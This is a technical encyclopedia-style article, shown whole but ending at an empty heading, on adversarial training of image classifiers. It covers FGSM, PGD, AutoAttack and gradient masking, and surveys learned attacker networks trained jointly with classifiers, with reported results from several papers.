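# Learned attacker networks in adversarial training

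## Adversarial training and the search inside it

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network robust against inputs altered to fool it. The network learns from altered inputs, either alongside the ordinary ones or in place of them. Most research on the method concerns image classifiers. Most of the computation goes into searching, for every training image at every training step, for the alteration that most harms the current classifier's performance. From 2017 on, several research groups tried giving all or part of that search to a second neural network, called a learned attacker, that trains together with the classifier. They hoped to reduce the computation the search needs and perhaps improve its results.

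### Adversarial examples and the budget

A classifier $f_\theta$ is a network with parameters θ that assigns a label to an image x, whose correct label is y. A perturbation δ is an array of small numbers to add to the pixel values. If the classifier labels x correctly and x + δ incorrectly, and δ is within the perturbation budget ε, then x + δ is an adversarial example. In most work on learned attackers, ε limits the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A person would normally give x and x + δ the same label.

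*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of why such small changes matter. A linear unit multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so thousands of imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the sum. The paper argues that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them.

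An attacker's options also depend on how much information it has about the classifier. In a white-box attack, it has the classifier's architecture and parameters, so it can compute gradients, which show the direction to change each pixel to raise the classifier's loss. In a black-box attack, it has only partial information. It may query the classifier and use the outputs, or build adversarial examples against a different network that may also fool the classifier. Adversarial training targets white-box attacks, which are harder to defend against, and the attack used during training has full access to the classifier.

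### The min-max objective

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. For a fixed classifier and a single image, the inner maximization searches for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, which is the problem of attacking the classifier. The outer minimization adjusts θ to lower the average of these worst-case losses. If that average came close to zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the classifier, whatever method an attacker used to find one.

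The outer half looks much like ordinary training. The developer finds a perturbation, adds it to the image, treats it as a constant, and takes a normal gradient step on θ. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result, this step lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the perturbation is a true maximizer. Neither condition holds for real networks. Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily in training, but their perturbations came from a strong search. The method depends on the quality of that inner search. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* that the gradient at a poor perturbation may even point against the gradient at the true worst case.

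### FGSM, PGD and what they cost

The cheapest search in common use takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss near x with its linear approximation, in which each pixel contributes its own change multiplied by its own gradient. Every pixel can then be settled separately: push it by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

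$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the worst perturbation exactly for a two-class linear classifier, but for a deep network it only estimates it from the slope of the loss at a single point, and a classifier can learn to make that estimate inaccurate. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples and cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on FGSM examples showed no robustness against a stronger search.

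That stronger search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats a smaller version of the same step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The search starts at a random point within the budget. At each step it computes the gradient at the current altered image, moves every pixel by the step size α, and applies the projection Π, which brings back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The search must also keep pixel values in the valid range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, so a pixel can move from its original value to the edge of the budget in four steps.

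Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD is good enough to stand in for the true maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses. The results are decent evidence about what gradient searches can reach, but they cannot rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that such searches miss.

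Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a variant of the objective, TRADES, that several learned attackers also use:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand term penalizes errors on clean images, and the right-hand term penalizes any change in the classifier's output within the perturbation budget. The factor 1/λ sets the weight of the right-hand term relative to the left. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92%, while accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20) rose from 49.14% to 56.61%. TRADES still needs an inner search, although it changes what that search maximizes.

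Ordinary training runs each image forward through the classifier once, then runs the error backward once to get the gradient for θ. Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass to get the gradient for the pixels, so ten-step PGD turns one pair of passes into eleven. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial training as "typically more than 10x slower" than ordinary training, which is consistent with this count. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a run of 100 passes through the data with ten-step PGD makes 50 million gradient computations for the attack alone. Almost nothing carries over from one search to the next, because PGD starts from a fresh random point each time it attacks an image.

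### One network for all the searches

This looks wasteful because the searches have so much in common. Xiong and Hsieh (2020) point out in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* that, at any moment in training, all the inner problems share the same loss function and the same classifier structure and weights, and differ only in the image and its label. PGD is a general-purpose method that does not use this similarity. A network trained on thousands of these problems might learn what their solutions look like and produce a good perturbation for the next image with little or no search.

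Besides speed, a learned attacker could offer a better search than PGD. To test whether PGD could be improved, Xiong and Hsieh added a line search that picked a suitable step size at each step. On MNIST, the classifier trained with this search kept 88.71% accuracy under PGD, against 87.33% for the one trained with a fixed step size. The gain is small, and the line search is too slow for regular use, but the result suggests that training against a better attacker can make a classifier more robust.

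Write $g_\phi$ for the learned attacker, with parameters φ, and let $a_\theta(x,y)$ stand for whatever it receives as input. That may be the image alone, or the image together with the classifier's gradient. For an attacker that outputs the perturbation directly, the joint problem, in essence as Jiang and colleagues state it, is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+g_{\phi^*}(a_\theta(x,y))),\,y\big)\Big] \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^* \in \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x+g_{\phi}(a_\theta(x,y))),\,y\big)\Big]$$

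Both networks work on the same number. The classifier's parameters move to lower it and the attacker's move to raise it. The difference from the min-max objective above is that the maximum now runs over φ, a single set of parameters for the entire dataset, instead of over a separate δ for each image. Nobody solves for φ* exactly, since the answer would change with the next update of θ. The two networks take turns instead, and one generic training iteration goes like this:

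1. Draw a small batch of images and labels.
2. Compute the attacker's input. If this includes the classifier's gradient, it costs one forward and one backward pass through the classifier.
3. Run the attacker to get a perturbation for each image. A common way to respect the budget is to end the network with a tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and to multiply by ε.
4. Run the classifier on the altered images and compute the loss.
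5. Send the gradient of that loss back through the classifier and on into the attacker, and change φ to raise the loss.
6. Change θ to lower the loss on the same altered images.

Some learned attackers steer a gradient attack instead of replacing it. Their appeal is that they can reduce computation. An attacker that uses one gradient needs about two pairs of forward and backward passes through the classifier, plus one pair through itself, while ten-step PGD needs eleven pairs through the classifier. Jiang and colleagues say that their attacker "amortizes" the computation of adversarial training, because the work of training φ is reused for every image.

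### The amortization gap

One network that answers for every image will usually answer less well than a thorough search on each. It has limited capacity, and the classifier it has learned to attack keeps changing. The amortization gap measures the shortfall:

$$\text{gap}(\theta,\phi;x,y) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) - L\big(f_\theta(x+g_\phi(a_\theta(x,y))),y\big)$$

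The gap between the true maximum loss and the loss the attacker finds cannot be negative if the attacker stays within the budget. No one can compute it exactly for a large network, because the true maximum is unknown. A stronger attack gives a lower bound. If PGD finds a loss of 3 where the learned attacker found 1, the gap is at least 2. Hand-designed attacks also fall short of the maximum. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the equivalent quantity for any attack, averaged over the data, and calls it the classifier's "obscurity" to that attack.

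The true worst-case loss is, by definition, the loss under the attacker plus the gap, but training minimizes only the loss under the attacker. That loss can fall because the classifier has become more robust, or because the gap has widened while the true worst-case loss stayed the same. Nothing in the objective makes gradient descent on θ favor robustness over a wider gap.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that a classifier trained against a one-step attack on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had learned to weaken the attack. Against an ordinary classifier, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. Against the classifier trained to resist it, the figure was 7%. That classifier's loss surface bent sharply around each image, so the local slope misled the attack. Tramèr and colleagues expected learned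 attackers to need careful tuning to avoid similar outcomes, in which one network overpowers the other.

Testing has the same problem in another form. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a named attack. On CIFAR-10, the same classifier from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under PGD-20. An image counts as safe when the attack fails on it, even though another attack might succeed, so robust accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on true robustness, and sometimes far above it. A defense called PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under its original test, but Uesato and colleagues brought its accuracy below 10% with a search that uses no gradients.

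*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows that the perturbation with the highest loss need not cause a mistake, so even a perfect maximizer of the loss can miss a perturbation that does. Suppose one allowed perturbation gives the right class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each, while another gives the right class 0.45 and a single wrong class 0.50. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right class, so it is higher for the first perturbation, even though only the second makes the classifier answer incorrectly.

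### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

The most common way for a weak defense to pass a strong-looking test is gradient masking, in which the classifier's gradients stop guiding attacks although adversarial examples remain. This can happen by accident when a classifier's raw scores are very large. The probability of the right class then rounds to 1 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to 0, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 classifier with this problem. Dividing all its scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD work again.

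In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defenses from one leading conference relied on masked gradients. PGD adversarial training was one of the two that did not. They also listed four warning signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and attacks do no better with a larger budget.

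These failures are the reason for testing with held-out attacks, meaning attacks that played no part in training the classifier. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled so that nobody has to tune anything:

- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
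- Targeted APGD pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss is a ratio of score differences, so inflating the scores does not blind it.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack is a black-box random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

The first three attacks in AutoAttack run for 100 iterations each, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense, not as the ultimate attack, so its result is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Plain PGD is also a held-out attack for a classifier trained only against a learned attacker, but it is a weak test if the classifier masks its gradients.

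## Networks that output a perturbation in one pass

The most direct replacement for the search inside adversarial training is a one-pass attacker, a network that outputs a perturbation in a single forward pass. Different groups have tried the image, the label, random noise and the classifier's gradient as inputs. The choice matters because the classifier changes at every training step, and of these inputs only the gradient changes with it.

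### A linear example

Take a linear classifier with two inputs and weights w = (2, −1). It assigns the label +1 when the score w·x is positive, and −1 otherwise. The budget ε is 0.1. For an input whose correct label is +1, the worst perturbation moves each value by the full budget against the sign of its weight:

$$\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) = (-0.1,\; +0.1)$$

The score is also the margin by which the classifier gets this input right. The perturbation reduces this margin by 0.3, with 0.2 coming from the first value and 0.1 from the second.

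Suppose a training step changes the weights to (2, 1). The old perturbation still lowers the margin by 0.2 through the first value, but it now raises it by 0.1 through the second, for a net reduction of only 0.1. The classifier is no more robust than before, because the perturbation (−0.1, −0.1) would still reduce the margin by 0.3. The training loss has fallen only because the attacker is out of date. Measured on the margin, the amortization gap has grown from 0 to 0.2.

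An attacker that receives the gradient adapts immediately when w changes. For an input labelled +1, the gradient of the loss always points along −w, so an attacker that has learned to output ε times the sign of that gradient stays correct for any w. An attacker that receives only the image has to store the answer for the current w in its own parameters φ and relearn it whenever w changes, which can be slow. Suppose the attacker computes its second output as ε·tanh(φ₂), and φ₂ has grown to 3. The output is then 0.995ε, and the slope of tanh at that point is about 0.01. If w changes so that this output should be negative, the first updates to φ₂ are only about a hundredth as large as they would be at φ₂ = 0.

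The gradient also contains information about the label. For an input labelled −1, the worst perturbation is the negative of the one above, and the gradient of the loss changes sign too. An attacker that receives only the image has to infer the label from it, so it must learn to classify images as well as perturb them.

For a deep network, the best perturbation also varies from image to image, and the gradient at the clean image describes the loss only near that image. The gradient is therefore a strong but incomplete guide to the best perturbation, whereas for the linear classifier it determines the best perturbation completely.

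### Attackers without the gradient

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained attackers against classifiers whose weights stayed fixed. Each attacker takes an image and outputs an altered version that the classifier should assign to a chosen wrong class. Its loss has two parts. One is the squared distance between the altered image and the original, multiplied by a factor β. The other compares the classifier's output with a target that ranks the chosen class first and keeps the remaining classes in order. The loss sets no hard limit on the change, and β alone controls how visible it is. On MNIST, lowering β from 0.010 to 0.001 raised one design's success rate from 66.6% to 91.4%, but the digits looked less like the originals.

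These attackers depended heavily on the weights they had trained against. One attacker fooled its target on 82.5% of images, but it fooled a second classifier with the same architecture and different starting weights on only 15.7%. An attacker trained against three classifiers at once fooled that second classifier on 34.7%. These results show that little of what the attacker learned was about images in general. They do not show that an attacker becomes ineffective within a few training steps, because two independently trained networks differ far more than one network does before and after a step.

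On ImageNet, some of Baluja and Fischer's attackers produced nearly the same perturbation for every image. One network that targeted the class "soccer ball" added the same faint piece of a ball to each picture and succeeded 78.8% of the time. An attacker can evidently do well against an undefended classifier while making little use of the image.

Baluja and Fischer also proposed using their attackers for adversarial training, but left this as future work and did not test it. The developer would train a set of attackers against a saved copy of the classifier and mix their output into the training batches. An altered image would enter a batch only if it currently fooled the classifier and stayed close enough to the original. When an attacker stopped succeeding, a newly trained one aimed at another class would replace it. This looked practical because training an attacker took hours, compared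 with weeks for the ImageNet classifier.

Wang and Yu trained the two networks together from random weights, in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019). They modelled the method on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Here the generator makes perturbations instead, and its opponent is the classifier. In the notation used so far, the game is

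$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\; F(\theta,\phi) = \sum_{i} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{i} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon\, g_\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

with λ set to 1, so clean and altered images count equally. The attacker ends in a tanh layer. Wang and Yu argue that an attacker with no access to θ resembles a black-box adversary, and black-box attacks are the ones they mainly hoped to resist.

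When both networks took one step at a time, the classifier overpowered the attacker. Training reached points where the attacker seemed unable to improve, although a few more steps on φ would have made it stronger. Wang and Yu responded by taking five gradient steps on φ, all on the same small batch, for every step on θ. On MNIST they repeated that five times, which makes 25 attacker steps per classifier step. They also added a gradient penalty to the classifier's objective:

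$$F(\theta,\phi) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_{\phi}F(\theta,\phi)\big\|^2, \qquad \gamma = 0.01$$

The added term penalizes the classifier according to how quickly the attacker could raise the loss by changing its parameters. This discourages steps that defeat the current perturbations but that the attacker can quickly counter, which can make the two networks oscillate. The penalty is zero wherever neither network can improve by a small change, so it does not affect which points are solutions. Its gradient involves second derivatives, which Wang and Yu approximate with one extra gradient evaluation at slightly shifted attacker parameters.

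They tested with ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/256. On CIFAR-10 with a small residual network, their classifier kept 44.28% accuracy under attack, against 41.16% for one trained on PGD examples. Its accuracy on clean images was much higher, at 91.08% against 75.30%. With a network ten times wider, PGD training did better under attack, reaching 60.15% against 49.55% for their method. Their method probably led on the small network because PGD training works poorly when the classifier has little capacity. PGD training also did better on MNIST, with 92.92% against 87.09%.

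In a black-box test using PGD examples made on a separate undefended network, the small classifier trained with the learned attacker had 79.48% accuracy and the PGD-trained one had 74.23%. The first classifier scored higher because its clean accuracy was higher. The attack lowered its accuracy by nearly twelve points, but lowered the PGD-trained classifier's by only about one.

Wang and Yu also trained one classifier against an attacker that received only random noise instead of the image, and another against an attacker that received only the label and so could produce just ten perturbations, one per class. Under PGD, these classifiers kept 35.16% and 37.70% accuracy, compared with 33.38% for a classifier trained against the usual image-based attacker. In the main experiment, a classifier trained against an image-based attacker of the same design and width kept 44.28%, so the setup of a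 run evidently mattered more than the attacker's input. Wang and Yu concluded that step sizes and the number of steps affect the outcome more than the attacker's architecture does.

After training, they froze the defended classifier and trained a new image-based attacker against it from scratch. Accuracy fell from 91.08% to 53.68%. The paper doesn't report the classifier's accuracy against the attacker used in training, but unless it was almost as low, that attacker was much weaker than a network of its kind could be. The same test lowered a PGD-trained classifier's accuracy only from 75.30% to 71.26%.

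In Baytaş and Deb's *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021), the attacker receives even less information, only 640 random numbers. A small network turns them into a perturbation the size of the image. Baytaş and Deb avoided the tanh layer because they found that it drove most values to the limits and made the perturbations too alike. They clipped the output to the range from −ε to ε instead, but clipping is also flat beyond those limits, so values there receive no gradient.

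An attacker of this kind cannot tell which label an image has. In the linear example, a perturbation that lowers the score hurts inputs labelled +1 and helps those labelled −1. Baytaş and Deb get around this by training the attacker on a quantity that ignores labels. They compare the classifier's internal features for a batch of clean images, h(x), with its features for the altered images, h(x̃), using an optimal-transport distance. This is the lowest total cost of moving one set of points onto the other:

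$$\mathcal{D} = \min_{T}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\big\|h(x_i)-h(\tilde{x}_j)\big\|_2^2$$

The number $T_{ij}$ is the share of weight moved from clean image i to altered image j, and all the weight must be assigned to altered images. The attacker is trained to increase the resulting transport distance. If the score in the linear example were the only feature, shifting it by 0.3 in either direction would count the same toward this distance. The classifier is trained to reduce both the distance and its cross-entropy on the altered images, so the distance is the attacker's objective and also a regularizer on the classifier.

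On CIFAR-10 this classifier kept 94.17% accuracy on clean images, close to that of ordinary training. Its measured robustness depended on the attack. The table compares it with PGD adversarial training as Baytaş and Deb report it. CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is an iterative attack that uses the difference between the classifier's raw scores instead of the cross-entropy.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Baytaş and Deb | PGD adversarial training |
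|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.99% | 62.64% |
| PGD-7 | 69.02% | 49.67% |
| PGD-20 | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| PGD-100 | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| CW, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |

Increasing the attack from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowers the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy by less than a point, so the 20-step attack was already nearly at full strength. The other classifier loses almost nine points, and another 21 under CW. Its lead under short attacks was mostly due to those attacks running for too few steps or maximizing the wrong loss. The method did better on other datasets. Under the 100-step CW attack, it kept 38.25% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 22.87% for PGD training, and 46.33% against 41.60% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

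### Attackers with the gradient

The first attacker to use the gradient came soon after Baluja and Fischer's proposal. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, gave their network the gradient and nothing else, not even the image. They wanted it to learn a better rule than FGSM's for turning a gradient into a perturbation. Write $p_y(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and Δ for the gradient of that probability with respect to the pixels. The attacker then minimizes

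$$p_y\big(x+g_\phi(\Delta)\big) + c\,\big\|g_\phi(\Delta)\big\|_2^2$$

The left-hand term rewards perturbations that make the correct label less probable. The right-hand term keeps them small, in place of a fixed budget. Lee and colleagues warn that c needs careful tuning. If c is too low, the attacker finds trivial solutions with huge perturbations, and if c is too high, the attacker outputs no perturbation.

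Lee and colleagues saw two possible advantages over FGSM. First, FGSM gives every image a perturbation of the same size, although some images are much easier to push across a decision boundary than others. The learned attacker receives the gradient at its original scale and can adjust the perturbation size for each image. Second, because a deep classifier is not linear, the attacker may be able to infer from the gradient's pattern how the loss behaves further from the image. When they trained the attacker against a fixed classifier, it beat the fast gradient method at small perturbation sizes, which supports their reasoning.

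The attacker is a plain stack of eight convolutional layers ending in tanh. In joint training, it takes one step for every step of the classifier. The classifier's loss is the average of the cross-entropy on clean and on altered images. Both networks use the same optimizer, but the attacker's learning rate is a thousand times lower. Such a low rate is more reasonable for an attacker that receives fresh information about the classifier's weaknesses with every gradient than for one that has to keep relearning them.

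The main result was higher accuracy on clean images. Over 50 repetitions on CIFAR-10 with a deliberately small classifier, average accuracy rose from 77.48% to 80.33%, while FGSM training reached 78.12%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 44.32% to 50.44%. The evidence on robustness is much weaker. Lee and colleagues tested only with one-step fast gradient attacks, computed on either the classifier itself or a separate network. Their classifier held up better than one trained on FGSM examples, but Tramèr and colleagues found on ImageNet that training against one-step attacks can produce a classifier that causes only such attacks to fail. Lee and colleagues report no PGD result that rules this out. Training took three to four times as long as with the fast gradient method.

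Wang and Yu objected instead that the two networks do not play a game over a single quantity, since the attacker minimizes a probability plus a size penalty while the classifier minimizes cross-entropy. They also objected that the gradient input makes the attacker's output depend on the classifier's parameters in a complicated way.

*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (Jiang et al., 2021) trains the attacker and the classifier on the same loss. The method, called L2L for "learning-to-learn", has three versions of the attacker. The first receives only the image, the second receives the image and the gradient of the loss, and the third applies the second twice.

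The gradient version takes the image and the gradient stacked together as six channels. These pass through a convolutional layer with 64 channels, then three residual blocks (groups of layers whose output is added to their input) with 128, 256 and 128 channels. A last convolution reduces the output to three colour channels. The resolution stays the same throughout, so the attacker can treat every pixel separately. A final tanh, scaled by ε, keeps the perturbation within the budget.

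Training alternates between one attacker step and one classifier step. Each iteration has three forward passes: the clean images go through the classifier to get their gradients, the images and gradients go through the attacker, and the altered images go through the classifier. Unlike Wang and Yu or Lee and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues leave clean images out of the classifier's loss. The two networks have separate optimizers and learning rates, a technique borrowed from GANs to keep training stable. The classifier's learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops three times over 100 epochs, while the attacker's stays at 0.001.

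The two-step version imitates a short run of PGD. The attacker produces a perturbation $\delta^{(0)}$ as before. The classifier then computes a new gradient at the altered image $\tilde{x}^{(0)} = x+\delta^{(0)}$, and the same attacker, with the same parameters, adds a correction:

$$\delta = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta^{(0)} + g_\phi\big(\tilde{x}^{(0)},\, \nabla_{x}L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}^{(0)}),y)\big)\Big)$$

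Each output lies within the budget, but their sum may not, so the projection Π brings it back within the budget. The attacker runs twice and needs two gradients, so it is no longer strictly a one-pass attacker. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two steps because training has to send gradients back through every step, and each added step requires more computation. An epoch with either gradient-based version still took much less time than an epoch of PGD training.

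The tests used a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reported results are the worst of five runs. In the table, "PGD adversarial training" is the baseline.

| Training method | Dataset | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 87.30% | 47.04% | not given | not given |
| L2L, image only | CIFAR-10 | 94.53% | 0.01% | not given | not given |
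| L2L, image and gradient | CIFAR-10 | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 53.5% |
| L2L, two steps | CIFAR-10 | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-100 | 62.68% | 23.75% | 22.06% | 25.95% |
| L2L, image and gradient | CIFAR-100 | 62.18% | 28.67% | 26.69% | 29.65% |
| L2L, two steps | CIFAR-100 | 60.95% | 31.03% | 29.75% | 32.28% |

Jiang and colleagues did not train the CIFAR-10 baseline themselves but copied its figures from earlier work, crediting Mądry and colleagues. The four-point and seven-point leads are therefore partly a comparison of different training setups. The CIFAR-100 comparison is fairer because they trained that baseline themselves, with ten-step PGD. L2L still leads by about five points with one step and seven with two, but loses half a point and nearly two points, respectively, on clean images. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had reached 56.61% under PGD-20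 with a hand-designed search, and neither version of L2L matched that figure.

The learned attackers were also strong attacks, reducing accuracy on the classifiers they had trained nearly as much as PGD-100, a hundred-step search. With a single output per image, the gradient attacker left its classifier with 49.68% accuracy, compared with 51.17% under PGD-20 and 47.72% under PGD-100. The two-step attacker left its own classifier with 52.71% accuracy, within a point of the result under PGD-100.

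Jiang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. They tried 100,000 random perturbations on each test image, and the classifier trained with the gradient attacker still had 82.67% accuracy, so random search did not find adversarial examples that PGD had missed. PGD also grew stronger with more steps and larger perturbation budgets, as it should without gradient masking.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a slim attacker that needs less computation, and its results give more reason for doubt. It shrinks the image partway through and enlarges it again, and its training was unstable until they added a connection that carries the original input straight to the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained against the slim gradient attacker scored 53.02% under PGD-20, higher than the one trained against the full-size attacker, but only 42.72% under CW, compared with 53.5% for the other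 classifier. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was slightly lower under the single step of FGSM (26.58%) than under the twenty steps of PGD-20 (27.37%). Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack outperforming an iterative one as a warning sign of masked gradients, although the difference here is less than a percentage point. Giving the attacker a second step improved results with the full-size attacker, but with the slim one it lowered the classifier's accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 to 46.12%. The benefit of L2L depends on an attacker design that preserves the full detail of the gradient.

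### How much the gradient explains

Jiang and colleagues attribute their results to giving the attacker the gradient, and their own comparison supports this. When the attacker received only the image, they report that it was severely unstable. Robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 0.01%, and the classifier performed like one that had never had adversarial training. But the missing gradient cannot fully explain this result, because Wang and Yu reached 44.28% under ten-step PGD with an attacker that also received only the image.

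Lack of information does not seem to be the problem, at least early in training. When Wang and Yu trained an image-based attacker against a fixed, undefended classifier, it cut accuracy from 91.59% to 6.08%, compared with 1.32% under PGD. Even an attacker that received only the label cut accuracy to 11.17%. So a network without the gradient can find good perturbations for an undefended classifier if the classifier is fixed. In joint training the classifier keeps changing, which puts the attacker in the position of the image-only attacker in the linear example after w has changed. Wang and Yu's five steps on φ for each step on θ address this directly by giving the attacker time to relearn. Jiang and colleagues gave their image-only attacker only one step on φ for each step on θ.

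Wang and Yu's image-based attacker was much weaker than PGD against a robust classifier. Even with as much training as it needed against a fixed PGD-trained classifier, it left 71.26% accuracy, while PGD left 41.16%. The classifier didn't change during the attacker's training, so the 30-point gap can't be due to the attacker having to keep up with it. L2L's gradient attacker came within two points of PGD-100 on its own classifier. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different networks and L2L's attacker had trained alongside the classifier it attacked. Still, such a large gap suggests that the gradient matters most late in training, when no easy pattern works on many images and the attacker has to find a separate weakness in each.

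Wang and Yu's gradient penalty may also have made the classifier more robust directly, in addition to stabilizing training. By the chain rule, the attacker's gradient $\nabla_\phi F$ contains the classifier's gradient with respect to the altered image as a factor. The classifier can therefore shrink the penalty by becoming less sensitive to pixel changes along the directions the attacker can use. In the linear example, that would mean smaller weights. With γ at 0.01, the effect might be slight. Wang and Yu report no run without the penalty and none with a single attacker step, so their results don't show how much the penalty and the extra attacker steps each contributed.

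Baytaş and Deb ran the corresponding test for their regularizer. When they removed the transport distance from the classifier's loss and left the attacker unchanged, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 57.50% to 24.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.53% to 6.66% on SVHN. Changing what the attacker maximizes had a much smaller effect on CIFAR-10, where the classifier kept 52.01% accuracy with the regularizer in place and an attacker trained on cross-entropy. Most of the measured robustness on CIFAR-10 therefore depended on the term that pulls the features of clean and altered images together, and perhaps not much on how well the perturbations were chosen. Baytaş and Deb don't report a run with the same regularizer and plain random noise, which would have shown whether the attacker needed to learn anything. Accuracy fell to 27.54% under CW, so part of what the regularizer added was probably resistance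 to PGD in particular.

L2L lacks a similar control. An attacker that receives the gradient can copy FGSM by multiplying the gradient by a large number before the tanh, which turns every value into ε or −ε. Only L2L's gain beyond FGSM comes from learning. Measuring that gain would require training the same classifier on FGSM examples with the same schedule and attacking it in the same way, but Jiang and colleagues' main white-box comparison includes no such classifier. The two-step version gained three points over the one-step version under PGD-20, but it is also unclear how much of this came from learning, because the two-step version used a second gradient at a better point, which helps a hand-designed attack too.

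## Recurrent networks that learn the attack's update rule

L2L's two-step attacker passes only the altered image from its first step to its second. A recurrent network also keeps a hidden state, a short list of numbers that it updates at every step, so each step can depend on all the gradients so far. Xiong and Hsieh used a very small recurrent network as a learned optimizer inside adversarial training. It takes the classifier's gradient, outputs the next attack step, and repeats this ten times for each image. It needs as many gradients as ten-step PGD, so any benefit has to come from using them better.

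### Learning to learn

Ordinary optimizers use a hand-written formula to turn a gradient into a step. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the formula with a recurrent network trained on example problems. They ran the network on a problem for a number of steps, summed the losses, and backpropagated through all the steps to the network's own parameters, a technique called unrolling. Each gradient the network receives also depends on the earlier steps, but they ignored that dependence to avoid computing second derivatives. To keep the network small, they applied the same weights to each of the problem's parameters separately, with a separate hidden state for each.

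Their optimizer trained a small MNIST classifier faster than Adam and other standard methods. It kept its lead for 200 steps, although it had been trained on runs of only 100, but it failed when the classifier used a different activation function. Such an optimizer works well on problems similar to those it was trained on, which suits adversarial training because the searches there are closely related.

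### The update rule

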